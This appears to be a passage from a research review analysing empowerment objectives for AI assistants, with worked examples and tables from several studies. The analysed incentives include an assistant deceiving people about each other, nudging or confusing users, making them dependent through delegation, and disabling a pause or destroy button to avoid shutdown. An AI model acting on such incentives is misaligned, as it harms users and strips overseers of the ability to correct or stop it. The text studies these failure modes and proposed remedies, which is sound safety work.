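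Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions. They chose 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty, judged by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded with only 39% of American participants on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated attempts, but with 31% on tasks where it had always failed. Part of the second gap may be chance, the optimiser's curse in reverse, because the researchers selected these tasks for their bad results. An agent with a 20% chance of succeeding at a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

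The agent's success rate also depended on the choice of simulator. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time with one model as the customer and 76% with another. A designer who tested an assistant with several simulators and reported the best result would overestimate its success rate, even if every simulator were reasonable.

The errors differed across groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white Americans who spoke Standard American English and with 39.4% of Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design, because Seshadri and colleagues had chosen equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level. The simulation was about right on average for the first group but overestimated the success rate for the second by more than ten percentage points. Among people aged 55 and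 over in the same two groups, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants.

This is a particular problem for Heitzig and Potham's objective, which gives the most weight to whoever has the least power. If the human model resembled these simulated customers, it would overestimate the power of people whom the agent served badly, and they would get too little weight. Such a model could misdirect the assistant's effort even if it were accurate for the average user.

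Neither study measured anyone's empowerment. The participants were acting out other people's requests, so they may have been less persistent or less upset than real customers. Zhou and colleagues caution that their results might not extend to other settings, including coding. But the experiments on empowerment rely heavily on simulated people. Myers and colleagues' partner in Overcooked and the person behind Heitzig and Potham's locked door were both programs. Ellis and colleagues did test their coding assistant with programmers, and changed its threshold after a pilot study. The comparisons on τ-bench suggest that success with a simulated person is weak evidence of how much power a real person would have.

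### What interaction logs can certify

Some errors show up in ordinary use. If an assistant expects people to find the right option 53% of the time, but they find it in only 29% of the choices it has logged, its model of them is wrong. About a hundred logged choices would be enough to distinguish the two rates.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' statistic gives a minimum for goal revelation from such a log by comparing people's success rate, P, with the rate expected by chance, C. C is the average number of candidate goals that each interaction satisfies, divided by the total number of candidates. Unlike the minimum based on goal-attainment power, this one allows a single interaction to satisfy several goals.

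The table applies the statistic to the menus, treating each option offered as one candidate goal.

| Person's β | Options offered | P | Minimum goal revelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 60% | 0.67 bits |
| 2 | 19 | 29% | 0.42 bits |
| 3 | 6 | 80% | 1.40 bits |
| 3 | 19 | 53% | 1.28 bits |

The check detects an assistant that overestimates people's abilities. When the assistant expands the menu from 6 options to 19 for someone with a β of 2, the minimum falls from 0.67 to 0.42 bits, even though the assistant's own score rises.

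The minimum doesn't detect an assistant that underrates people. A person with β = 3 has more power with 19 options than with six, but the minimum is higher with six. The log contains only the goals on the menu, so the 13 missing goals don't lower the minimum. If the company included all 19 goals, and people who wanted a missing one picked at random, P would fall to 25% and the minimum to 0.32 bits, making the withheld options obvious. But the company would have to know what people wanted and couldn't find, and many of those people will have left.

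Even a correct result doesn't show that people reach their goals, because the statistic measures only how much the outcome reveals about the goal. For example, if a panel with four doors always opened a wrong one, P would be zero, but the statistic would still be 0.42 bits because each visit would rule out one possible goal. The company therefore has to check that P is higher than C before treating the result as good news.

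The statistic also depends on judging whether each person achieved their goal, and Zhou and colleagues' study shows that automatic judgments can be unreliable. People rating their own conversations disagreed with τ-bench on 71% of those it had marked as failures, which they considered successes, and on a third of those it had marked as successes, which they considered failures or only partly successful. Opposite errors can cancel out in an average, but a company relying on the automatic check would often be wrong about which people it had helped.

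Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the statistic to monitor an assistant and not to train it, because rewarding a system based on a measurement of itself corrupts the measurement. An assistant trained on the statistic could raise P by steering people towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

Their other guarantees start from goal-attainment power, which the assistant calculates from its model of the human, so they cannot be checked against a log in this way. An assistant that assumes β is 3 expects a 53% success rate with 19 options and can derive a minimum of 1.28 bits of goal revelation. That minimum is correct if the person's β is 3. If β is really 2, goal revelation is only 0.42 bits, about a third of the supposed minimum. The proof is valid, but it applies to the modelled person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that refining the model through interaction could extend the guarantees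 to the real person, if someone could also bound the model's remaining error.

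## Whether the objective rewards changing the person or their controls

It is harder for an assistant to refine its model of a person through interaction if it is also changing that person. An assistant changes people whenever it teaches, warns or persuades them, and most measures of power depend on how people act. It can therefore raise its score on these measures by changing what a person does, even if the person can't achieve anything new.

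Suppose a panel has two reliable buttons that open different rooms. A visitor presses the first button 97% of the time because they want that room 97% of the time. Their effective empowerment is 0.19 bits, since anyone who knew their habits could nearly always predict which room they would open. If the assistant nudges them into pressing both buttons equally often, their effective empowerment rises to 1 bit, although the buttons and rooms haven't changed.

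The nudge could make the visitor want the second room more often, or confuse them so that they press at random. The table compares these effects, assuming the human model is accurate and the visitor makes mistakes only when confused.

| The visitor | Effective empowerment | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power | Gets the room they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the nudge | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
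| Now wants both rooms equally often | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Now presses at random | 1 | 1 | −1 | 50% |

Effective empowerment rewards both nudges equally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the information in a person's actions into a part that reflects the person's goals and a part that comes from randomness in how the person pursues those goals. Confusing the visitor raises only the random part. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe pursuing a goal and maximising this information as opposite activities, because someone who pursues a goal efficiently acts with little randomness.

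Empowerment doesn't depend on how the visitor chooses, so it gives the assistant no reason for either nudge. Goal-attainment power penalises confusion and doesn't depend on what the visitor wants, but it rewards other changes to the person, as Heitzig and Potham's examples show.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains this kind of incentive with a thought experiment in which the assistant can choose its effect on one thing, such as the visitor's habits, separately from its effects on everything else. If that choice would affect its score, the assistant has an incentive to control the visitor's habits. This incentive requires a causal path from the assistant's action, through the habits, to the score. Effective empowerment has such a path because its formula includes the person's habits.

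Whether an assistant learns to use the path depends on its training. Ellis and colleagues trained their coding assistant on finished programs, so it had no programmer to influence during training. Myers and colleagues' assistant learned by trial and error, but its partner in Overcooked was a program with fixed habits. These experiments therefore can't show whether an assistant would learn to change a real person's habits to raise its score.

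### Teaching, labels and commitments

Many changes to a person are welcome. In Heitzig and Potham's example of the two unlabelled buttons, the person has to guess which button requests task A and which requests task B, so they have −1 bit of goal-attainment power. If the assistant ignores the buttons and does A, the person has 0 bits, because one goal is certain and the other impossible. If the assistant instead labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a person with β = 2 would choose correctly 88% of the time and have 0.63 bits.

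The labels help only if people can use them. With ζ at 2, labelling beats doing A when the person would choose correctly more than 71% of the time. If the assistant wrongly estimated the person's accuracy at 65%, it would do one of the tasks without asking. The person would lose the choice, and the assistant would never see the correct choices that could have shown its mistake.

In their 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham prove that commitments help more generally. They assume a perfectly rational person, an assistant that always takes the highest-scoring action, and goals that don't depend on whether the assistant makes a commitment. Under these assumptions, committing in advance to what it would have done anyway never lowers the assistant's score and usually raises it. The assistant behaves the same way with or without the commitment, so the whole benefit comes from changing what the person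 knows. Someone who knows what the assistant will do can plan at least as well as someone who doesn't. Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant maximising empowerment would have no reason to make such commitments, because its score leaves out what people believe.

A complex assistant has to decide what to tell people about its behaviour, because few could absorb a full description. Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant with a limited number of buttons to label. It could sort the possible goals into one group per button, find the plan that best serves each group, move each goal to the group whose plan serves it best, and repeat the last two steps. Someone with an unusual goal would have to settle for the closest plan.

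The case for teaching is less developed. Heitzig and Potham say only that their "intuition" is that the assistant would teach people useful skills. The formula supports this if the human model allows people to improve. Suppose a lesson would raise the person's β from 2 to 4 at the labelled buttons, and so their power from 0.63 to 0.95 bits, but they would have zero bits while it lasted. If the assistant adds up the discounted bits, a lesson of n steps is worthwhile when

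γⁿ × 0.95 > 0.63

This allows lessons of up to about 40 steps when γ is 0.99, but only three when γ is 0.9. An assistant that doesn't look far ahead will therefore teach very little, even with a perfect model of how people learn.

### False beliefs and overrated decisions

Heitzig and Potham's objective can also reward deception. In their example, two people each have one goal, and each decides whether to give way to the other or push ahead. The table shows each person's chance of success, with the first person's listed first.

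| | Second person gives way | Second person pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First person gives way | 75%, 75% | 33%, 100% |
| First person pushes ahead | 100%, 33% | 17%, 17% |

Each person does better by pushing ahead if they expect the other to give way, and by giving way if they expect the other to push ahead. When both have correct and certain beliefs about each other, one pushes ahead and always succeeds, while the other gives way and succeeds a third of the time. But if the assistant can make each believe the other will push ahead, both give way and each succeeds three quarters of the time.

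The assistant prefers the deception because it raises the average chance of success from 67% to 75% and because the objective gives extra weight to whoever has less power. With ζ at 2 and the recommended weighting between people, the deception raises the joint score by about 1.5 bits. The person who would have pushed ahead loses a guaranteed success without being asked.

Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such effects are undesirable, since the assistant would cause them only when they raised people's combined power. The outcome is indeed fairer and better on average, but in the example the assistant can reach it only by deception. Two people who didn't know which of them would end up giving way could both gain from an enforceable agreement that each would do so, and an assistant able to plant beliefs could probably also propose one. The deception may also not last. Heitzig and Potham's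 2025 model treats people's beliefs about each other as fixed, but real people who kept seeing each other give way would soon stop expecting the opposite.

Because β can vary with the situation, the assistant can also raise its score by choosing the circumstances in which a person makes decisions. This is welcome when it means letting someone sleep before signing a contract. But the score rises just as much in situations where the model assigns a higher β and the person's actual β is no higher.

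Suppose the assistant can present the choice between A and B at a desk or on a phone. It correctly estimates β as 3 at the desk, which gives 0.86 bits. On the phone it assumes β is 4, perhaps because people answer quickly and rarely complain, but the true value is 1. It will therefore move the decision to the phone, expecting the person to have 0.95 bits when they will actually have 0.10. The same overestimate produced menus with too many options, but here it leads the assistant to move the person to the setting where its model is most wrong.

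### A copilot that steadies the craft

An assistant can also change the controls instead of the person. The main experiment on this with real users is Du and colleagues' 2020 study of Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They trained a copilot that could override the player's commands. It was rewarded for successful landings but couldn't see the flags, so it had to rely on the state of the craft and the player's last 20 commands.

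One version of the copilot also received a bonus for empowerment. Du and colleagues calculated it by simulating ten random command sequences from the craft's current state and measuring how widely the final positions varied. This is a rough substitute for channel capacity, but it was fast enough for the copilot to learn while people played.

They first tested both versions with simulated pilots, each with a different flaw. The table shows the percentage of successful landings.

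| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no commands | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Often repeats its last command | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped most when the pilot made random mistakes and made almost no difference when the pilot was slow to react. The first row shows that some of the successes needed no pilot.

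Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each version, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds without the bonus and 33% with it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also said the copilot with the bonus made parts of the game easier. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the craft at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but this difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions asked.

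The players' comments suggest that the copilot helped by slowing and steadying the craft, though this reduced their control over the side thrusters somewhat. Most players could work with this, and the most common answer to whether they preferred this copilot was the strongest possible yes. So the assistant took away some direct control, but people were better able to do what they wanted.

The trade worked only because Du and colleagues kept the bonus small. When they gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The formula rewards hovering because a craft in the air can still go to many places, while one on the ground cannot. It also measures where the craft could go under random commands, and overriding the player does not reduce that range. The landing reward, which is unrelated to empowerment, kept the copilot useful.

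### Useless switches and swapped buttons

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' board of useless switches shows that hovering is an instance of a more general problem. An assistant that maximises empowerment prefers the seven switches to the four goals because their scores grow at different rates over time. A person with m switches can flip one or none at each of T steps, while a person with N goals can reach one of them at any step, or none at all:

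switches: T × log₂(m + 1)

goals: log₂(N × T + 1)

The value of the switches grows in proportion to time, but the value of the goals grows only with the logarithm of time, because reaching a goal ends the process. With four goals and five steps, even one useless switch is worth more than the goals (5 bits versus 4.39), because someone could flick it on and off in 32 different patterns and the formula counts every pattern.

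Part of this comes from counting whole histories. If only the final state counts, as in Klyubin and colleagues' original definition, one switch is worth 1 bit however long the person plays with it. But the board of seven switches still scores higher over three steps, at 6 bits to 2.32. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the real world resembles the board, because people care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies. An assistant could therefore raise a person's empowerment by adding controls over details that nobody cares about.

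Swapped buttons are a separate problem. Four buttons can open four doors in 24 arrangements, and in nine of these every button opens the wrong door. If the visitor's behaviour doesn't change, empowerment, effective empowerment and goal revelation are the same for all 24. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no measure with this property can guarantee that people succeed. Researchers use similar measures to help robots invent their own skills, where the swap is harmless because nobody else relies on the labels.

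These measures neither reward nor discourage swapping the buttons, so a small advantage elsewhere could determine whether the assistant swaps them. For example, if the swapped wiring were slightly more reliable, an assistant maximising empowerment would choose it.

Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan faced this problem in 2022 with an interface that learns together with its user. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recount, they observed that randomly rearranging the keys does not change the information between a command and the next state. They therefore added a second quantity, the information between the current state and the user's command. They assumed that a confusing interface makes people's commands more erratic, and so less dependent on the current state.

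Suppose visitors to the four-button panel see a sign telling them which room they need, and all four rooms come up equally often. A visitor who understands the panel always presses the right button, so the sign determines the press. The information between command and next state, given the sign, is zero, and the added quantity is 2 bits. For a confused visitor who presses at random, the first quantity is 2 bits and the added one is zero. If the two quantities have equal weight, each visitor's total is 2 bits, so the addition removes the reward for confusing people but doesn't favour a clear interface. If the doors sometimes fail, the addition does favour a clear interface, because the room then reveals less about the confused visitor's press, while the sign still fully determines the other visitor's.

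Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer goal-attainment power, which needs no assumption about erratic commands. But it requires the assistant's model of the human to track what people believe about the buttons, since a visitor may learn a permanent rearrangement within a few visits. If the model left out this learning, the assistant would treat the rearranged panel as useless forever. If the model assumed people learn faster than they do, the assistant would rearrange the buttons too often.

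### Penalising false expectations

To discourage lies about other people, Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty for the difference between what people expect of each other and what the assistant's model predicts they will do. In the example of giving way, the deception only requires each person to think the other is slightly more than 60% likely to push ahead. Suppose the penalty measures, in bits, each person's surprise when the other gives way. That surprise is log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.32 bits each and 2.64 in total. The deception adds about 1.5 bits to the joint score, so the penalty prevents it if it subtracts at least 0.57 bits from the score for each bit of surprise.

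This remedy leaves teaching and labelling intact. Heitzig and Potham expect it to encourage the assistant to share what it knows about how people behave, which is often useful. But the remedy judges your expectations against the assistant's own human model. If the model wrongly predicts that your neighbour will break a promise, the assistant gains by persuading you that they will. It could also reduce the penalty by changing the neighbour's behaviour to match your expectations.

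The penalty covers only beliefs about other people, so it would not discourage the assistant from nudging the visitor at the two-button panel, moving a decision to the phone, or leaving someone with a false belief about what a button does. A designer could add penalties for other false beliefs, but each would require the assistant to model what the person believes and to know the truth about the subject.

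### Freezing the human model

Another option is to learn a model of how a person behaves, then hold it fixed while the assistant learns what to do. Heitzig and Potham's training procedure has these two phases, though they do not present it as a protection against manipulation. Fixing the model prevents the assistant's training from altering it to produce higher scores. But a fixed model can predict different behaviour in different situations, so the assistant can still gain by moving people to situations where the model overrates them.

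To remove the incentive to change the person, the designer would have to keep the person's modelled habits, beliefs and skills fixed, whatever the assistant did. The assistant would then have no incentive to teach. The 40-step lesson would reduce the person's power while it lasted and not increase it afterwards, because β would still be 2 in the model. If the person learned anyway, perhaps from a friend, the assistant would keep offering a menu that suited them before they learned.

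*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with assistants that maximise a person's satisfaction and can also affect what satisfies them. In one example, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them at first but comes to want them. Showing them scores −100 at the first step, by Bob's original standards, and +100 at each later step, by his new ones. An assistant that judges each step by Bob's standards at the time will therefore convert him if it has more than two steps.

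An assistant that always uses Bob's initial standards leaves him alone if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the assistant should often do nothing.

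Their results concern preferences, which empowerment was meant to avoid. An assistant that measures goal-attainment power doesn't have to choose between Bob's old and new tastes, but it faces the same dilemma with his old and new abilities. If it measures the power of the current Bob, it can gain by changing him, and if it measures the power of the initial Bob, it has no reason to help him grow.

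Carroll and colleagues also observe that the same mathematics can describe both welcome and unwelcome changes. In the two-button panel example, the visitor who comes to want both rooms equally often may have discovered a love of music in the second room, or may have fallen for an advertisement. The numbers are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can reward one change and not the other.

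### Ignoring effects that pass through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the incentive without deciding which changes are good. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The assistant's score then counts only those effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part:

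score(action) = value if the assistant takes the action, but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action

At the two-button panel, the delicate part is the visitor's habits, and the default action is to say nothing. The assistant scores the nudge as if the visitor would still press the first button 97% of the time. The score is 0.19 bits with or without the nudge, so the assistant gains nothing by nudging. Repairing a stuck door would still raise the score, because a visitor with the same habits could then get through. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this kind of objective gives the assistant no incentive to control the delicate part.

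Treating skills as delicate removes the reward for teaching, just as a frozen model does. A lesson works by changing the person, so the score stays at 0.63 bits however much the person learns. Labels have the same problem if beliefs are delicate, because they help only people who read and believe them. A designer could preserve teaching by protecting only preferences and leaving skills and beliefs open to influence. But the deception in the example of giving way also works through beliefs, so the assistant would be free to lie again unless the designer added a penalty for deception. Protecting only preferences and penalising deception looks like the most promising combination, though it requires a human model that can separate what someone wants from what they know and can do. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this separation can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

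The method also needs a human model for a more basic reason. Its score describes a world in which the assistant has nudged the visitor but the visitor has developed as if it hadn't. Nobody can observe that world, because the same visitor can't be both nudged and left alone. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments cannot determine these scores, except for effects one step ahead. The assistant has to calculate them from a causal model of how the person would have developed without it. The method therefore loses one of the main attractions of effective empowerment, which is that an assistant can estimate it from records of what people did.

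An assistant with no incentive to change people may still change them as a side effect of other things it does, so Farquhar and colleagues require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically, but note that proving stability is an open problem. Skills may not be stable, since people can lose them by not using them. An assistant with this objective would have no reason to prevent that. If it took over a task, it would get credit for the result, and its score wouldn't fall when the person forgot how to do the task.

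## Whether control that runs through the assistant is the person's own

An assistant that takes over a task can still leave the decision to the person by acting only when they ask. Measures of power give this arrangement a high score. Someone who can do four household repairs alone has 2 bits of empowerment. If an assistant will carry out any of 64 repairs on request, the person has 64 actions with distinct results, and their empowerment is 6 bits. Their goal-attainment power is also 6 bits if each repair is one goal and they never ask for the wrong one. Their effective empowerment is 6 bits too if they vary their requests evenly. With this assistant, someone who has never held a wrench gets the same score as a plumber, because asking for a repair counts as an action just as doing it does.

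The score can even be higher when people ask the robot to do something than when they do it themselves. Du and colleagues preferred a robot that clears boxes from a hallway to one that carries the person along it, but the formulas don't include that preference. If the person would reach any given room 90% of the time on foot and 99% of the time when carried, carrying gives them 0.28 bits more goal-attainment power (with ζ at 2), however many rooms there are. The robot therefore scores higher by offering to carry the person than by moving the boxes.

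Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to work largely through requests. In their example of an assistant with a limited number of buttons to label, the person chooses a plan by pressing a button, and the assistant carries it out. They welcome this and call the result a "transparent instruction-following assistant".

### Tools, helpers and alternatives

There is a good case for counting control that runs through the assistant as fully the person's own. People have always acted through tools and one another. A wheelchair does not disempower its user, even though they might be stuck without it. Few people could grind their own lenses or keep their own water clean, so an assistant that ignored all outside help would rate nearly everyone in a modern city as powerless. It might also refuse to fetch things for someone who will never be able to fetch them unaided.

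Unlike a wheelchair, an assistant chooses how to respond. The company that runs it can also change its behaviour, raise its price or withdraw it. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies Emerson's 1962 theory of power to AI systems that keep track of a user's commitments and preferences. In that theory, A's power over B grows as B depends more on what A controls, and shrinks as B gains alternatives. Such an AI system can work without the user's memory, but the user may come to need the system's. The user's dependence deepens if they can't take the records to another provider, or if they start to believe that they couldn't cope alone.

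This explains why the wheelchair seems harmless, since its user can usually buy another. It also suggests that alternatives can reduce dependence without the person learning anything. If two equally good assistants each fail 10% of the time, independently, the person has no working assistant only 1% of the time. The benefit disappears if both run on the same servers, or if only one of them knows the person's affairs.

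If a score's model treats the assistant as permanent and obedient, the score does not reflect the person's dependence on the assistant's cooperation. The model gives that cooperation a probability of one, so every request that the assistant could fulfil counts in full.

The assistant can also gain power. In Heitzig and Potham's example of the robot that opens boxes of switches, people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody can use would delay the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than people do, and it will use its switches if that is the only way to open more boxes. The same could happen with a research robot, since it might make some findings that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem while people's power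 is growing too. It seems more serious if people's gains depend on the robot's continued help, because the robot would then have more power than they do and could take theirs away.

### Comparing power with and without the assistant

The obvious check is to calculate a person's power twice, with the assistant and without it. But "without it" can mean that the assistant never came or that it came and then left. In the repairs example, suppose the person forgets how to do two of their four repairs while the assistant does the work. A different assistant does no repairs but coaches the person until they can do 16 alone. The table gives the person's power in bits.

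| | Delegation | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| While the assistant is there | 6 | 4 |
| After it leaves | 1 | 4 |
| If it had never come | 2 | 2 |

Delegation makes the person dependent. Their unassisted ability is 1 bit lower than if the assistant had never been there, and 3 bits lower than if it had coached them. Even if they had forgotten nothing, they would have missed the chance to learn.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a test called non-obstruction, which compares an assistant that is on with one that stays off. An assistant passes if, for every goal in a chosen set, a person who pursued that goal would do at least as well with it on:

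V(goal | on) ≥ V(goal | off), for every goal in the set

For each goal, V is how well the person would do on average, given how they would act if they had that goal. The test treats each goal separately, so a large gain on one goal can't make up for a loss on another. An assistant that always fixes the boiler, whatever the person wants, obstructs someone who would otherwise have fixed the tap.

If the delegating assistant will never leave, it passes the test, because the person could do four repairs without it and can now get those four and 60 others by asking. If there is any chance that it will leave, it fails, because the person could have been certain of doing the two forgotten repairs and now needs the assistant for them. One proposed amendment would tolerate a small loss on each goal. If the tolerated loss were 2%, delegation would pass only if the assistant were absent at most 2% of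 the time. This standard is strict, but applying it requires predicting both the assistant's absence and what the person will forget. It also protects only the skills that people would have had without the assistant, so an assistant that preserved the person's ability to do all four repairs and taught them nothing would pass.

Like goal-attainment power, non-obstruction needs a human model because it depends on how the person would pursue goals they may never have had. The researcher who proposed it accepts that nobody can work this out in practice, and offers the test as a way to think about AI systems, not as a rule for training them. A critic pointed out that if someone did use it as a rule and assumed that people pursue every goal skilfully, the assistant could leave people in a position where an expert would thrive but anyone else would face disaster. For example, it might replace a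 simple boiler with a better one that only an engineer could run safely.

The comparison with "off" is also a problem if the person would respond to the assistant's absence by switching on a nearly identical one, because the two sides of the inequality would then be almost equal, however dependent the person became.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, the study of assistants and bystanders in small grids, uses a measure that comes closer to asking whose control it is. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* compares a trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same surroundings:

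disempowerment = effective empowerment with the reference − effective empowerment with the trained assistant

The result is positive if the trained assistant has reduced the person's influence. Effective empowerment depends on what the person's actions change, so it separates states they reach by their own actions from states that others bring about. For example, if a shuttle carries a visitor between four rooms in a random order, the visitor can still get to every room, so a measure that only counted accessible places would show no loss. But nothing the visitor does affects which room comes next, so their effective empowerment is zero, compared with 2 bits if they chose rooms evenly at the four-button panel.

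Whether an assistant counts as disempowering someone depends on the reference assistant it is compared with. In one of the grids, a bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box there because moving it would never have helped the user. The study counts this as disempowerment because its reference assistant moved boxes at random, which sometimes freed the bystander. If the reference assistant had done nothing, leaving the box in place would not have counted as a loss for the bystander. A random reference can also make an assistant look better than it is, since random moves may block people too.

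A more basic limitation is that the measure treats delegating a repair the same as doing it. A request is the person's own action and determines what happens next, so the 64 requests count as 6 bits of the person's own influence. The simulated people in the experiments also behaved in fixed ways, so they couldn't lose a skill. To detect dependence, researchers would have to let people use an assistant for a while, then take it away and measure what they could still do, as some studies of AI users try to do. A simulation would need a human model that learns and forgets.

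### Planning for a breakdown

Heitzig and Potham suggest that the designer add to the assistant's model of the world a chance, at every step, that the assistant will stop working. The assistant then has a reason to leave people able to manage alone, because it expects to be absent from part of the future it is trying to improve.

How large the chance must be depends on how the assistant averages over good and bad outcomes. Let a be the share of the time that it expects to be absent. On average bits, delegation is worth

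6(1 − a) + 1a = 6 − 5a

and coaching is worth 4, so coaching wins once a exceeds 40%. Heitzig and Potham's objective is more cautious. With one person and its adjustable exponents at 1, the assistant minimises the average of 2 to the minus power. This quantity is 1/64 when the person has 6 bits and 1/2 when they have only 1 bit, so a moment of helplessness counts 32 times as much as a moment of full assistance. The averages are

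delegation: (1 − a)/64 + a/2

coaching: 1/16

Coaching now wins once a exceeds 3/31, or about 10%. The table converts the cautious average back into bits.

| Share of time absent | Delegation, average bits | Delegation, cautious average | Coaching, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 5% | 5.75 | 4.65 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.50 | 3.96 | 4 |
| 20% | 5.00 | 3.15 | 4 |
| 40% | 4.00 | 2.26 | 4 |

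Heitzig and Potham recommend a per-step breakdown rate higher than one minus the assistant's discount factor, which means more than 1% for a discount factor of 0.99. If the breakdown is permanent, a 1% rate means that about half of the discounted future comes after the breakdown, which is enough for coaching to score higher by either method. If learning and forgetting take effect at once, the rate only has to exceed about one in 920 per step for coaching to score higher on the cautious average, and about one in 150 on average bits.

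An assistant that hardly ever breaks down would have to plan on the false assumption that it breaks down more often. This might make it neglect slow projects that need its help throughout. A designer could reduce this problem by choosing a breakdown rate nearer the lower figures, though those figures depend on the numbers in the example.

A harsher version assumes that the assistant may turn hostile and try to minimise people's power. This makes delegation riskier, because a hostile assistant can do more harm to someone who relies on it for everything. If it could reduce the delegating person to 0 bits but the coached person only to 3, coaching would score higher on the cautious average once the expected share of time under a hostile assistant exceeded about 5%.

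In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, the assistant reverses the sign of its score from the moment it turns hostile, which has the intended effect. The 2026 version reverses the sign of a logarithm instead, which removes nearly all of the protection. The score for a steady future contains a sum over its discounted steps, which comes to 100 when the discount factor is 0.99. Reversing the sign of the logarithm turns multiplication by 100 into division by 100, so the hostile future has only one ten-thousandth of the weight it should have. A designer could avoid the problem by reversing the sign of the sum, as the 2025 version does.

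Assuming that the assistant will break down also produces the preference that Du and colleagues wanted, because a hallway stays clear after the robot that cleared it stops working, but a broken robot can't carry anyone. The assumption wouldn't count against the wheelchair either. If the user will never walk, a ramp or a spare chair would raise their power in the assistant's absence, but taking the chair away or insisting on walking lessons would not.

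All of this depends on the assistant's model of the human, which has to include what the person can do alone and how practice and disuse change that. If the model treats skills as fixed, the assistant will expect the person to have 2 bits on their own whichever approach it takes. It will then see no benefit in coaching and will choose delegation, however likely a breakdown is. If the model exaggerates how fast people learn, the assistant will give lessons to someone who only needed the boiler fixed.

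### Off switches

Someone who can switch an assistant off has a check on its behaviour. Heitzig and Potham's assistant may remove that check, and is more likely to do so the more the person depends on it. In their example, the assistant can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A working pause button raises the person's power slightly because it gives them one more option, but they can do less while the assistant is off.

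Say that the person can reach y goals with the assistant running and x goals with it off, and that the assistant expects to be off for a share p of the time. With the exponents at 1, the 2026 formulas imply that it will prefer a working pause button to none if

γp < (x + 1) / (y(y − x))

where γ is the assistant's discount factor. The difference y − x measures how much the person depends on the assistant, and the limit on p falls as that difference grows. The table gives the limit for γ = 0.99, including the two repair assistants.

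| Goals in reach with it running | Goals in reach with it off | Disables the pause button if it expects to be off more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9.2% of the time |
| 100 | 50 | 1.0% of the time |
| 64 (delegation) | 2 | 0.08% of the time |
| 16 (coaching) | 16 | Never disables it |

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham thought this was a minor risk. They calculated that an assistant that lets a person reach 100 goals, and expects a 1% chance of being paused, would disable both buttons only if the person could reach no more than about one goal without it. The 2026 formulas raise that threshold to about 49 goals. Under either version, the assistant would rarely leave the destroy button working, because destruction makes the loss permanent. In the 2025 example, it would do so if it expected only a one-in-1,000 chance at each step that the button would be used, and the person could reach at least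 92 of the 100 goals alone.

Some resistance to shutdown is defensible. A life-support machine shouldn't stop because someone brushed against a switch. As with deception, Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such resistance is undesirable. But the assistant decides whether to resist based on its own estimate of how much it contributes. If the person could reach 90 goals alone but the assistant estimates only 50, it will disable a pause button that it expects them to use 5% of the time. With a correct estimate, it would have kept the button. The person then can't pause it to correct the error. The formula also counts the button as one more goal, which leaves out its main purpose of letting people stop an assistant that has gone wrong.

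A designer could instead remove the incentive directly. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to the goal. Most goals are not corrigible, because an AI usually achieves a goal better by continuing to pursue it. Hudson's method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any update. An empowering assistant trained this way would judge its actions as if the pause button did nothing, so it would gain nothing by disabling the button. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports tests in navigation puzzles and on language models writing code, in which the systems accepted shutdown and goal changes and still performed well when nobody intervened.

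Carey and Everitt define a related property, shutdown instructability, and prove that it preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. It is a variant of the idea that an AI should follow an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. A person's dependence on the assistant makes it hard to say what counts as inappropriate influence. The delegating assistant may never argue against a shutdown, but a person who switches it off goes from 6 bits to 1, whereas a person who switches off the coaching assistant loses nothing.

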